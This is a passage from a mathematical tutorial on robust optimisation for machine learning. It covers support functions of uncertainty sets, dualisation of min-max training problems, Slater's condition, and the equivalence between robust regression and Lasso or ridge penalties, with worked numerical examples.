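Bertsimas and colleagues report that this relaxation is exact. It also allows fractional values of Γ. With Γ = 1.5, the adversary adds all of the largest product and half of the second largest. In the worked example, where each coordinate can move by 0.2, the worst-case loss is 7.84 for Γ = 1 (the same as for the ℓ1 ball), 9.61 for Γ = 1.5, and 11.56 for Γ = 2 (the same as for the box).

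Writing the sum of the Γ largest terms as linear constraints can require one constraint for each choice of Γ terms, which means 142,506 constraints for 30 features and Γ = 5. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists an equivalent set of linear constraints that needs only 31 extra variables in this case.

### Building larger sets from smaller ones

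Real uncertainty seldom matches one row of a table, but several ways of combining sets preserve the closed form.

Shifting a set by a vector a adds a·θ to its support function. That is where the term x̄·θ in the table comes from.

A linear map A sends X to the set AX of all points Ax. Since (Ax)·θ = x·(Aᵀθ),

S_AX(θ) = S_X(Aᵀθ).

The ellipsoid's formula is a case of this rule, because the ellipsoid is the image of a ball under C^(1/2). Bertsimas and colleagues state a version for any norm. If the set consists of all x with ‖M(x − x̄)‖ ≤ ρ for an invertible matrix M, then s(θ) is ρ times the dual norm of (Mᵀ)⁻¹θ. A diagonal M gives each feature its own scale.

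Sums arise when two sources of error act together. Suppose a sensor has noise of Euclidean length at most 0.1, and someone then rounds every reading, adding an error of at most 0.1 to each coordinate. The total error ranges over the sum of a ball and a box, which Ben-Tal and colleagues describe as a box with "rounded corners". The adversary picks the two errors independently, so the support functions add:

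S_(X+Y)(θ) = S_X(θ) + S_Y(θ).

For θ = (3, 4) the largest shift is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.2, and the loss in the worked example becomes 10.24.

Products work in the same way for separate groups of features. If the first group can take any value in X and the second can independently take any value in Y, the support function of X × Y is S_X at the first group's coefficients plus S_Y at the second's. A feature with a known value is a group whose set is a single point. The London squares of Luxenberg and colleagues have this form and give s(θ) = 0.5|θ₁| + 0.5|θ₂|, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the coefficients of the two coordinates in kilometres.

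For a union, the adversary can choose whichever set is worse, so

S_(X∪Y)(θ) = max{S_X(θ), S_Y(θ)}.

If a flat is within ρ of one of two addresses, c and c′, the support function is the larger of c·θ and c′·θ, plus ρ‖θ‖₂. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that the analyst doesn't need to construct the convex hull of the two discs. A union of sets is usually not symmetric around any point, so the analyst then has to compute S_X(θ) and S_X(−θ) separately.

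### A square cut by a disk

Intersections arise whenever the analyst has two facts about the same features. They make the uncertainty set smaller, which is desirable, but the adversary must then choose a single point that satisfies both conditions. Knowing the worst point for each condition alone may not help find the worst point in the intersection.

One of the London squares has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the city centre is at (0, 0) and the flat lies 1.2 km from it, we follow Luxenberg and colleagues and keep the part of the square inside the 1.2 km disk around the centre. The disk cuts off the far corner, which is 1.41 km away, so the formula for the support function now depends on the direction of θ.

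- For θ = (1, −1), the square's worst point is (1, 0). It lies inside the disk, so the square's formula still holds and gives 1.
- For θ = (1, 1), the disk's outermost point is about (0.85, 0.85). It lies inside the square, so the disk's formula holds and gives 1.70.
- For θ = (3, 1), the square's worst point is outside the disk and the disk's is outside the square. The adversary settles at about (1, 0.66), where the arc meets the side of the square, for a value of 3.66.

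In the last case the square alone gives 4 and the disk alone gives 3.79, so the smaller of the two support functions is only an upper bound. It is also a poor substitute because the minimum of two convex functions is usually not convex. In two dimensions one could write a formula for each range of directions, but modelling software would not recognise the list of cases as a convex function, and the number of cases can grow rapidly with the dimension. Bertsimas and Margaritis (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens*, put the combination rules into prompts for ChatGPT and describe the support function of an intersection as "not explicitly representable". Like Ben-Tal and colleagues, they split θ into one part for each set and add the parts to the solver's variables.

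Some intersections do keep a closed form. Two boxes with parallel sides intersect in another box. The budget set above is the intersection of a box and a scaled ℓ1 ball. Luxenberg and colleagues illustrate their software with a set that looks harder, the vectors in the Euclidean unit ball that have no negative entries and a first entry of exactly 0.25. The remaining entries then have a length of at most √(1 − 0.25²), or about 0.968, and the adversary sets an entry to zero wherever its coefficient is negative. The support function is

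0.25θ₁ + 0.968‖(max(θ₂, 0), …, max(θ_d, 0))‖₂,

which is convex and explicit. It is worth looking for such a formula before adding variables, though for most intersections there is none to find.

### Ellipsoids for missing and noisy features

A missing feature's possible range may be so wide that a box is useless, but the other features usually narrow it. For example, a person's height helps predict their weight. Shivaswamy and colleagues use this kind of information to construct an ellipsoid for each incomplete record.

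They start from the mean μ and covariance matrix K of the features. For one record, let a mark the available features and m the missing ones, and split μ and K accordingly. The best linear guess for the missing part is

μ_m + K_ma K_aa⁻¹ (x_a − μ_a),

and the covariance matrix of what remains uncertain is

K_mm − K_ma K_aa⁻¹ K_am.

The record, with its gaps filled by the guess, is the centre x̄ of the ellipsoid. The remaining covariance gives the ellipsoid's matrix C, with zeros in the rows and columns of the available features. Because of these zeros, C has no inverse and the ellipsoid is flat in the directions of those features, which cannot move. The formula s(θ) = γ√(θᵀCθ) still holds if we define the set as all points x̄ + C^(1/2)v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ γ.

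Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. In one record, the first feature is 1 and the second is missing. The predicted value of the second is 0.8, with a remaining variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With θ = (1, 2) and a target of 3, the filled-in record has a residual of −0.4 and a squared loss of 0.16. Under imputation, the usual practice, the filled-in value is treated as if it had been observed, so the record appears to fit almost perfectly. The robust loss with γ = 1 is (0.4 + 2 × 0.6)² = 2.56.

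For classification with the hinge loss, the margin of an incomplete record falls by γ√(θᵀCθ). Each incomplete record adds a second-order cone constraint and each complete record adds linear ones, so the problem is a second-order cone program (SOCP). The same construction covers noisy features, except that every feature can move and C is the covariance matrix of the noise.

Shivaswamy and colleagues also connect γ to a probability by requiring the margin to reach its target with probability at least κ. If the uncertain features follow a normal distribution, γ is the κ-quantile of the standard normal, which is 1.28 for κ = 0.9. If the analyst knows only the mean and covariance and wants the guarantee to hold for every distribution that has them, γ must be √(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 3 for the same κ, more than double the radius in the normal case. For κ below one half, the normal formula makes γ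 negative, and the problem is no longer convex.

Their regression methods use the ellipsoids less directly. One of them bounds √(r² + θᵀCθ), which is the root of the expected squared residual and not a worst case. Aghasi and colleagues do minimise a worst-case squared loss. In the notation used here, and up to a constant factor, it is

(|r| + γ√(θᵀCθ))²,

the same expression that the ellipsoid gives. Yet they define their set in another way. For each θ, they allow all missing values whose combined contribution to the prediction is within γ standard deviations of its expected value. This set is a slab between two parallel planes. It extends to infinity if more than one feature is missing, and it turns as θ changes. The ellipsoid fits between the planes and touches both, which is why the losses agree.

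The ellipsoid is a more convenient description than the slab because the general proof that a worst-case loss is convex applies to it directly. That proof takes the supremum over a set that stays the same for every θ. Aghasi and colleagues note that it does not carry over to their slab, because the slab's constraint is not convex in θ.

The ellipsoid is only as accurate as its mean and covariance, which the analyst has to estimate from the incomplete data. These estimates can be biased if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, if people with high incomes tend to leave the income question blank, a guess based on those who answered will usually be too low. The ellipsoid then has the wrong centre, and its radius, which reflects only the spread among those who answered, may be too small to include the true value.

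## How does duality turn a min-max problem into a min-min problem?

The support function of the London square cut by a disk has no usable formula, so the constraint S_X(θ) ≤ t still contains a maximum over infinitely many points, which a solver cannot handle. Dualisation replaces this maximum with a minimum. If the minimum is at most t, then some choice of its variables gives a value of at most t, and the solver can search for that choice and θ together.

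### Adding up inequalities

Suppose X is a non-empty, bounded polytope {x : Dx ≤ b}, where each of the m rows of the matrix D, with the matching entry of b, gives one linear inequality. One way to prove an upper bound on x·θ is to multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them.

Suppose the set is a unit square with one corner cut off, defined by 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. For θ = (3, 2), we can bound θᵀx = 3x₁ + 2x₂ by adding multiples of these constraints. Adding three times the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 to twice the constraint x₂ ≤ 1 gives 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 to twice the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 gives the tighter bound 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4. No combination can give a smaller upper bound, because 3x₁ + 2x₂ equals 4 at the point (1, 0.5), which is in the set.

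In general, put the multipliers in a vector λ with m non-negative entries. The left-hand sides add up to x·θ when Dᵀλ = θ, and then every x in X satisfies

x·θ = x·(Dᵀλ) = (Dx)·λ ≤ b·λ.

The last step holds because Dx ≤ b and λ has no negative entries. This is weak duality: every such λ gives an upper bound on S_X(θ). Strong duality is the further fact that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

S_X(θ) = min { b·λ : λ ≥ 0, Dᵀλ = θ }.

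At the worst point x*, some of the inequalities hold with equality (x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 in the example). By a form of Farkas's lemma, if θ were not a non-negative combination of their rows, the adversary could move from x* in a direction that raises x·θ without breaking any inequality, so x* would not be the worst point. There is therefore a suitable λ that puts weight only on inequalities with no slack at x*. For that λ, (Dx*)·λ equals b·λ, so the bound is exact.

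### From "for every x" to "for some λ"

What a solver needs is a test for the constraint, and strong duality supplies one:

S_X(θ) ≤ t exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies Dᵀλ = θ and b·λ ≤ t.

If such a λ exists, weak duality gives S_X(θ) ≤ b·λ ≤ t. Conversely, if S_X(θ) ≤ t, then the λ that attains the minimum has b·λ = S_X(θ) ≤ t. The constraint doesn't need a "min" because, as Gorissen (2015) points out for a similar step in *Robust fractional programming*, a constraint that holds for some value of the extra variables also holds for the best value.

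Robust ERM with a non-increasing loss had one support-function constraint per data point, S_{X_i}(−θ) + y_i ≤ −z_i. If each X_i is a polytope {x : D_i x ≤ b_i}, the problem becomes

minimise Σ_i f(z_i) over θ, z and λ_1, …, λ_n, subject to θ ∈ Θ and, for every i,
λ_i ≥ 0, D_iᵀλ_i = −θ, b_i·λ_i + y_i ≤ −z_i.

The inner maximisation is gone, and the problem now minimises over all the variables. This is what Luxenberg and colleagues mean by turning a min-max problem into a min-min problem. The new constraints are jointly linear in θ, z and the λ_i; a product of θ and λ_i would have destroyed convexity. With the hinge loss and linear constraints on θ, the whole problem is a linear program. A loss that depends on |z| needs a second vector of multipliers per point because it involves both S_{X_i}(θ) and S_{X_i}(−θ).

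### Sets with curved sides

The argument is nearly the same for a disk or an ellipsoid. Let s = b − Dx be the slack. For a polytope, every entry of s must be non-negative. In conic form, s must lie in a closed convex cone K, meaning a closed convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. An important example is the second-order cone, the set of vectors whose first entry is at least the Euclidean length of the remaining entries.

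The multipliers now come from the dual cone K*, which contains every λ with λ·s ≥ 0 for all s in K. If Dᵀλ = θ, then

x·θ = (Dx)·λ = b·λ − s·λ ≤ b·λ,

so weak duality holds as before. The non-negative vectors and the second-order cone are each their own dual cone, so the condition on λ is one that solvers already handle.

For a Euclidean ball of radius ρ around x̄, the slack is s = (ρ, x − x̄), which must lie in the second-order cone. If λ = (λ₀, w), the condition Dᵀλ = θ becomes w = −θ and the bound is x̄·θ + ρλ₀. Since λ must also lie in the cone, λ₀ ≥ ‖θ‖₂. The lowest bound is therefore x̄·θ + ρ‖θ‖₂, so solving the dual problem by hand gives the earlier closed form.

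Some sets need helper variables before they fit this form. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of the numbers x with x² + 2x⁸ ≤ 1. With helper variables t₁, t₂ and t₃, the inequalities x² ≤ t₁, t₁² ≤ t₂, t₂² ≤ t₃ and t₁ + 2t₃ ≤ 1 describe the same set, and a second-order cone can express each inequality that contains a square. If the slack is b − Dx − Ew, where w is the vector of helper variables, the multipliers must also satisfy Eᵀλ = 0, so that w cancels out of the sum.

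### Slater's condition

Weak duality needs no assumptions, but strong duality for curved sets does, usually Slater's condition. For a set defined by inequalities, this condition requires a point of the set where every nonlinear inequality holds strictly. Linear inequalities may hold with equality, which is why polytopes needed no such condition. In conic form, it is enough that some x puts the slack in the interior of K. If the condition holds and the support function is finite, the maximum equals the minimum, and some λ attains the minimum.

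Whether a set satisfies the condition can depend on the constraints used to describe it. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021) note in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the set {0} satisfies the condition when written as {x : x = 0} but not when written as {x : x² ≤ 0}.

The effect shows up in an interval from −ρ to ρ, written as x² ≤ ρ². For any multiplier μ > 0 and any x in the interval,

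θx ≤ θx + μ(ρ² − x²) ≤ θ²/(4μ) + μρ².

The best multiplier is μ = |θ|/(2ρ), which gives the correct value, ρ|θ|, but grows without limit as ρ shrinks to zero if θ ≠ 0. At ρ = 0 the bound is θ²/(4μ), which can be made arbitrarily close to zero but equals zero only if θ = 0. So although the true constraint S_X(θ) ≤ 0 holds for every θ when ρ = 0, the dualised constraint holds only for θ = 0. An analyst who tries a series of radii down to zero could run into this problem. Writing the set as |x| ≤ ρ avoids it.

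Zhen and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty set is bounded, the dualised problem has the same optimal value as the original if some choice of the decision variables strictly satisfies all the robust constraints. In robust ERM, such a choice always exists when Θ is the whole space, because the analyst can loosen every constraint by changing z_i. But the dualised problem may have no optimal solution. Its optimal value is then only approached as the multipliers grow, which can cause numerical trouble.

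Without boundedness, the two values can differ. Zhen and colleagues adapt a textbook example: minimise e^(−x₁) subject to x₁²/x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, where the fraction counts as 0 if both numbers are 0. The constraints force x₁ = 0, so the minimum is 1, but the dual problem has the value 0. The gap disappears if we rewrite the problem in the equivalent form of minimising the constant 1 over x₂ ≥ 0.

### The cheapest split

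An intersection combines the inequalities of two sets, so its multipliers fall into two groups. One group combines the inequalities of X into a vector v, and the other combines those of Y into the remainder, θ − v. For a given v, the lowest bounds are S_X(v) and S_Y(θ − v). The support function of the intersection is therefore the cheapest way to split θ between the two sets:

S_{X∩Y}(θ) = min over v of { S_X(v) + S_Y(θ − v) }.

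Half of this is easy to check directly. If x is in both sets, then x·θ = x·v + x·(θ − v), and the two terms are at most S_X(v) and S_Y(θ − v). For the other half, Ben-Tal and colleagues require the relative interiors of the two sets to have a point in common. (The relative interior is the interior within the smallest flat space that contains the set. For a disk lying in three-dimensional space, it is the disk without its rim.)

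Suppose the errors u in two features have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and a separate check on the second feature guarantees |u₂| ≤ 0.6. The uncertainty set is the part of a disk that lies in a slab, the strip between two parallel lines. Let θ = (3, 4). With the disk alone, the adversary would choose u = (0.6, 0.8), for a shift of 5, but this violates the bound on u₂. The best allowed choice sets u₂ to 0.6 and makes u₁ as large as the disk permits, which gives u = (0.8, 0.6) and a shift of 3(0.8) + 4(0.6) = 4.8.

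The dual splits θ into v for the slab and θ − v for the disk. The slab doesn't limit u₁, so its support function is infinite unless v₁ = 0. For v = (0, v₂), it equals 0.6|v₂|. The disk's support function adds the length of the remaining vector, θ − v = (3, 4 − v₂).

| Slab's share v | Disk's share | Cost from slab | Cost from disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.6 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
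| (0, 1.75) | (3, 2.25) | 1.05 | 3.75 | 4.8 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 3 | 5.4 |

The smallest bound from any split is 4.8, which equals the maximum the adversary can achieve. At that split, the disk's worst point for its share (3, 2.25) is (0.8, 0.6), which is also one of the slab's worst points for (0, 1.75), so a single point attains both parts of the bound. For any other split in the table, the disk's worst point is not one of the slab's worst points, so the sum is larger than the value any single point can attain.

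The same method gives the true value in the London example. With θ = (3, 1), the square alone gave 4 and the disk alone 3.79, but the true value was 3.66. The split with the smallest sum assigns about (1.49, 0) to the square, which contributes 1.49, and (1.51, 1) to the disk, which contributes 2.17, for a total of 3.66. Unlike the smaller of the two support functions, the sum S_X(v) + S_Y(θ − v) is convex in θ and v together, so the solver can minimise over both at once.

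### Any dual point gives a safe bound

The split v = 0 in the table is not optimal, but it still gives a valid upper bound of 5 on the shift. If the residual at the recorded point is 2 and the loss is squared, the worst-case loss is (2 + 4.8)² = 46.24, while the bound from this split is (2 + 5)² = 49. A model trained with such bounds is more cautious than necessary, but its worst-case loss never exceeds the bound.

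Searching on the adversary's side has the opposite risk, because stopping early can understate the worst-case loss. For example, u = (0.6, 0.6) is allowed but not optimal, and a search that stops there gives a shift of 4.2 and a loss of 38.44, below the true worst case. The analyst would then think the model is more robust than it is. If computing time is short, it is therefore safer to solve the dual approximately, for instance by fixing the split in advance by some rule, which removes the extra variables. Running both searches gives lower and upper bounds on the worst-case shift, here 4.2 and 5.

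### The general theorem

So far the adversary has maximised a linear function of x. Ben-Tal and colleagues handle any constraint of the form

g(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every x in X,

provided that g is concave in the uncertain data x. Their theorem uses the concave conjugate of g, which for a slope vector v is

g_*(v, θ) = inf over x of { v·x − g(x, θ) }.

Rearranging this definition gives g(x, θ) ≤ v·x − g_*(v, θ) for every x. The right-hand side is a plane with slope v that lies on or above the graph of g, and −g_*(v, θ) is the lowest height at which such a plane can sit. Taking the largest value of both sides over X gives

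sup_{x ∈ X} g(x, θ) ≤ S_X(v) − g_*(v, θ).

This is weak duality again, with one bound for each v. The theorem states that the best v makes the bound exact, so that θ satisfies the robust constraint if and only if some v satisfies

S_X(v) − g_*(v, θ) ≤ 0.

The result assumes that X is convex, closed and bounded, and that the nominal data point lies in the relative interiors of both X and the region where g is finite. The proof applies Fenchel duality, the version of strong duality for the difference between a convex and a concave function.

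As an example without θ, the function g(x) = 2x − x² increases on the interval from 0 to 0.5, so its maximum there is 0.75, at x = 0.5. The concave conjugate of g is −(v − 2)²/4 and the support function of the interval is max(0, 0.5v), so the upper bound on the maximum is max(0, 0.5v) + (v − 2)²/4. At v = 0 the bound is 1, which is the maximum of g over the whole line. At v = 1, which is the slope of g at the worst point x = 0.5, the bound is 0.75 and equals the maximum over the interval.

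The support function depends only on the set and the conjugate only on g, so the analyst can change either the set or g without recalculating both functions. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* uses this to introduce a set for quantities such as prices or power demand. Large boxes and ellipsoids can contain negative values of these quantities, which may leave the robust problem with no solution. The paper instead measures how far each parameter is from its nominal value by t − ln t − 1, where t is the ratio of the two. This grows without limit as t approaches zero, so the set contains only positive values, and the theorem gives the dual form. Concave constraints also arise naturally, and Ben-Tal and colleagues mention the variance of an outcome whose probabilities are uncertain. The variance is concave in the probabilities because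 it is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean.

### Why convex losses still fit

Robust ERM seems to violate the theorem's main assumption, concavity in x, because f(x·θ − y) is convex in x. Suppose we apply the theorem directly to a function g that is convex and finite everywhere. Then v·x − g(x) is concave in x. A nonconstant concave function on the whole space is unbounded below, so the infimum is minus infinity and the bound is plus infinity, unless g is affine with slope v. The bound is still valid, because weak duality doesn't need concavity, but an infinite bound is useless.

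Duality gives a min-min problem when we apply it to the residual instead of the loss. We first use the two-end formula, which shows, for example, that the worst case for a non-increasing loss is f at the smallest residual. Finding that residual means maximising −x·θ, which is linear in x, so the theorem applies. The conjugate of this function is finite only when v = −θ, so only the multipliers that describe the set remain to be chosen. The convex loss stays outside the dual problem, as part of the ordinary minimisation over z_i.

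This order of steps also relies on each data point having its own uncertainty set. Gorissen and den Hertog (2013), in *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions*, show that giving each term of a sum its own worst-case variable is exact when the terms' uncertain values vary independently. If the terms share uncertain values, this usually gives only an upper bound on the worst case. Suppose one number u between −1 and 1 enters two losses, max(0, u) and max(0, −u). Each loss can reach 1, but their sum can't exceed 1, and separate variables would give a worst case of 2. Gorissen and den Hertog list several published inventory and production planning models that use separate variables without mentioning that they overstate the worst case.

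### Primal worst equals dual best

The whole robust problem has a dual, as does the adversary's part of it. Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, describe the whole problem's dual with a manufacturer and a merchant. The manufacturer plans production to maximise profit from limited resources. The merchant wants to buy those resources as cheaply as possible, but must offer at least as much for them as the manufacturer could earn by using them.

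Suppose the manufacturer has 100 kg of steel, each product earns €10, and each needs between 4 and 5 kg. A robust plan has to work even at 5 kg, so the manufacturer makes 20 products and earns €200. The merchant must pay at least €10 for the steel in one product. If a product needs 4 kg, the merchant pays €2.50 per kg, or €250 in total. If it needs 5 kg, the merchant pays €2 per kg, or €200 in total. The robust manufacturer's profit therefore equals the merchant's cost when the merchant may assume whichever steel requirement makes that cost lowest. Beck and Ben-Tal call this "primal worst equals dual best". In the dual, the uncertain data become variables that the optimiser may choose within their uncertainty set.

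For general convex minimisation problems, they prove that the dual best value is never higher than the robust value. The two are equal if the objective and constraints are concave in the uncertain data and the robust problem is bounded below and satisfies Slater's condition. They show that equality can fail without concavity, using a regression with one data point and the absolute error as the loss, which is convex in the feature. The feature can take any value from 1 to 3, and the target is −2. The best coefficient is θ = −1, which makes the residual range from −1 to 1, so the robust value is 1, while the dual best value is 0.

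Splitting the absolute error into its two ends restores equality. The worst-case error is at most t if xθ + 2 ≤ t and −xθ − 2 ≤ t for every x from 1 to 3. Both expressions are linear in x, and the dual may choose a different x for each. Take x = 1 in the first and x = 3 in the second, with weights 3/4 and 1/4:

¾(θ + 2) + ¼(−3θ − 2) = 1.

The terms in θ cancel. Since neither expression can exceed the worst-case error, their weighted average can't either, so no θ has a worst-case error below 1. The dual solution gives the two data values and the weights that prove θ = −1 is optimal. Dual points for the whole problem thus give lower bounds on the lowest achievable robust loss, while the multipliers λ_i give upper bounds on the loss of a particular θ.

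The dual best problem, as first written, contains the product of an unknown weight p and an unknown feature value x, which is not convex. Replacing the product with a single variable w = px removes this difficulty here, because the constraint 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 becomes p ≤ w ≤ 3p, which is linear. Zhen and colleagues use the same substitution for general convex sets. They also extend the principle to unbounded uncertainty sets, which they need when the adversary chooses a distribution.

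This gives a second way to solve a robust problem. For robust linear programs, Gorissen describes it as taking the dual with the data fixed, turning the data into variables, and then removing the resulting products of variables. The multipliers of the final problem give the solution of the original one. According to Zhen and colleagues, the main advantage of this form is that it uses the functions defining the uncertainty set directly. Dualising the adversary's maximum requires the conjugates of these functions, which may have no explicit formula.

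### How large is the dualised problem?

If m linear inequalities in d features describe each X_i, then with a non-increasing loss each data point adds m multipliers, the variable z_i, d linear equations and one inequality. A loss that depends on |z| needs twice as many multipliers, equations and inequalities, but still only one z_i per point. The table gives the totals for 1,000 data points and 30 features, where each X_i is a box around its data point, described by 60 inequalities.

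| Formulation | Variables per point | Equations per point | Total variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 1 | 0 | 1,060 |
| Dualised, non-increasing loss | 61 | 30 | 61,030 |
| Dualised, loss depends on \|z\| | 121 | 60 | 121,030 |

All three totals include the 30 coefficients, and the closed form also has 30 shared variables for their absolute values. Dualising a box is unnecessary because a closed form exists, but the comparison shows how much larger the problem would be without one. The dualised problem is 60 to 120 times as large. When L general convex inequalities describe each set, every inequality gets one multiplier and its own share of θ, so each support function adds L(d + 1) variables. In every case, the size grows in proportion to the number of data points.

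Much of this growth is avoidable if the uncertainty sets differ only in their centres. If X_i consists of x̄_i plus any displacement in a common set U, then S_{X_i}(−θ) = −x̄_i·θ + S_U(−θ), and the last term is the same for every point. One vector of multipliers and one variable to bound S_U(−θ) are then enough for the whole dataset. For the 30-feature box, the total falls from 61,030 to 1,091. Since a box is symmetric, the same multipliers also work for both ends of the residual in regression.

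The London flats can't share multipliers in this way, because the disk cuts each square differently. But only two of the nine features are uncertain, and the square and the disk each have a closed-form support function, so the support function of their intersection needs only a split v with two entries. Squared loss requires two such support functions per flat. For the 1,000 flats on which Luxenberg and colleagues train their model, that makes 4,000 split variables, 1,000 bounds z_i and 9 coefficients, or 5,009 variables linked by 2,000 constraints.

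## When is robust training the same as regularisation?

Regularisation adds a penalty for large coefficients to the training loss, which discourages a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression adds λ‖θ‖₂² to the squared loss and shrinks all the coefficients, while the Lasso adds λ‖θ‖₁ and sets many of them to exactly zero.

The worst-case losses derived so far also increase with a norm of θ, and sometimes that norm separates out as a penalty. With the absolute loss and a ball of radius ρ around each of the n data points, the total worst-case loss is

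Σ_i (|r_i| + ρ‖θ‖_*) = Σ_i |r_i| + nρ‖θ‖_*,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. With the squared loss, the norm stays inside each square and multiplies the residuals. To get a separate penalty for least squares, we have to limit the adversary's changes to the whole data matrix instead of to each data point.

### Errors in columns and the Lasso

Let A be the data matrix, with data points as rows and features as columns, and let r = Aθ − y be the vector of residuals. The adversary may add a vector δ_j of Euclidean length at most c_j to column j. If one sensor records feature j, c_j limits that sensor's total error over the dataset, and the adversary decides which readings to spoil. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, propose this set for features that come from noisy pre-processing with errors of known size. They prove that, for every θ,

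max ‖(A + Δ)θ − y‖₂ = ‖Aθ − y‖₂ + Σ_j c_j|θ_j|,

where Δ is the matrix with columns δ_1, …, δ_d.

The proof has two halves. The perturbation changes the residual vector from r to r + Σ_j θ_jδ_j. By the triangle inequality, the length of the new vector is at most

‖r‖₂ + Σ_j |θ_j|‖δ_j‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σ_j c_j|θ_j|,

so the adversary cannot exceed the right-hand side of the theorem. To reach it, the adversary makes every column push the residual vector in the direction it already points. Let u = r/‖r‖₂, or any vector of length 1 if r is zero, and let δ_j = c_j sgn(θ_j)u, where sgn(θ_j) is the sign of θ_j. Each δ_j is short enough, and the residual vector becomes r + (Σ_j c_j|θ_j|)u, whose length equals the bound.

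For example, suppose two data points have residuals r = (3, 4), with coefficients θ = (2, −1) and limits c = (0.5, 1). The residual vector has length 5, and the penalty is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The adversary adds (0.3, 0.4) to the first column and (−0.6, −0.8) to the second, so the point with the larger residual gets the larger errors. The residuals become (4.2, 5.6), a vector of length 5 + 2 = 7.

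If all the c_j equal c, the penalty is c‖θ‖₁, as in the Lasso. The theorem adds this penalty to the length of the residual vector, whereas the usual Lasso adds it to the squared length. Squaring the worst-case loss doesn't give the Lasso, because (‖r‖₂ + c‖θ‖₁)² has a cross term. Minimising ‖r‖₂ + c‖θ‖₁ is called the square-root Lasso, and it has the same solutions as the Lasso after a change of weight. If θ̂ minimises ‖r‖₂ + c‖θ‖₁ and leaves a non-zero residual vector r̂, it also minimises ‖r‖₂² + λ‖θ‖₁ with λ = 2c‖r̂‖₂, as multiplying the first problem's optimality condition by 2‖r̂‖₂ shows. So c measures only the error in the features, while λ also depends on how well the model fits. This difference helps later in choosing a radius when the noise level is unknown. Lu (2026) gives the equivalence a section in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*.

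Robustness also explains why the Lasso drops features. Suppose feature j, with column a_j, has a coefficient of zero. Giving it a small non-zero coefficient helps only if a_j is correlated with the residual vector r. Let u be the unit vector along r, and c_j the allowed error in the column. If |a_j·u| ≤ c_j, the adversary can subtract (a_j·u)u from the column, making it orthogonal to r. Adding any multiple of the column then cannot shorten the residual vector, so the coefficient stays at zero. Xu and colleagues note that a feature keeps a non-zero coefficient if it is relevant under every allowed perturbation.

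This protects the loss but not the coefficients. The same paper proves that a method that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where stability means that deleting one data point barely changes the fitted model.

### Budgets shared between features

So far each column has had its own limit. Suppose the adversary may instead choose the limits c = (c_1, …, c_d), subject to a joint constraint. For any c, the worst case adds c·|θ| to the length of the residual vector, where |θ| is the vector of absolute coefficients, so the adversary chooses the allowed c that maximises c·|θ|. If the constraint is ‖c‖_p ≤ ρ, the maximum is ρ times the dual norm of θ. Each of these norm penalties therefore protects against some set of errors.

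For p = 2, the constraint says that the squares of all the entries of Δ add up to at most ρ². The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm of Δ. The worst-case loss is then

‖Aθ − y‖₂ + ρ‖θ‖₂,

which is the case that El Ghaoui and Lebret studied. They interpret the method as Tikhonov regularisation, of which ridge regression is the simplest form, and point out that it gives a rigorous way to compute the penalty weight. If the budget also covers errors in the targets, the usual extra feature with a coefficient of 1 makes the penalty ρ√(‖θ‖₂² + 1).

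In the example with θ = (2, −1), a Frobenius limit of 1 on the whole perturbation adds √5 ≈ 2.24 to the worst-case length of the residual vector, while separate limits of 1 on each column add 3. The penalty ‖θ‖₂ rarely removes single features because, under a shared limit, the adversary perturbs each column in proportion to |θ_j|. It barely perturbs a feature with a tiny coefficient, so setting that coefficient to zero barely reduces the penalty. Under separate limits, the adversary always perturbs column j by the full c_j, so the penalty grows by c_j per unit of |θ_j|, however small the coefficient is.

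Most joint constraints have no such formula, and then dual variables return. Suppose the budgets satisfy linear constraints Tc ≤ s and c ≥ 0. Finding the largest c·|θ| is a linear program, and Xu and colleagues replace it with its dual:

minimise ‖Aθ − y‖₂ + s·μ, subject to μ ≥ 0 and |θ_j| ≤ (Tᵀμ)_j for every j.

If two columns may each move by at most 1 and their total movement may be at most 1.5, the allowed budgets form the square with a cut corner from the earlier duality example. For θ = (3, −2), the penalty is then 4, compared with 5 under the separate limits alone. Constraints of this kind can also describe data in which at most k features are corrupt but nobody knows which. In that case, the penalty is the sum of the k largest values of c_j|θ_j|.

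The penalty has a plus sign because the analyst assumes the worst about the errors. Total least squares, an older method for noisy features, uses the opposite assumption and chooses the small change in A that gives the best fit. In the constrained form that Bertsimas and Copenhaver compare with robust regression, a minimum over the errors replaces the adversary's maximum. With a Frobenius limit of ρ, this minimum is ‖r‖₂ − ρ‖θ‖₂, or zero if that is negative. The minus sign rewards large coefficients, although the set of possible errors is the same as in robust regression.

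### When the penalty is only an upper bound

For a fixed θ, the adversary changes the residual vector r by w = Δθ, so whether the penalty is exact depends on the shape of the set of possible w. If the Frobenius norm of Δ is at most ρ, w can be any vector of Euclidean length up to ρ‖θ‖₂. The adversary can therefore always choose a w of maximum length in the direction of r, which makes the triangle inequality an equality.

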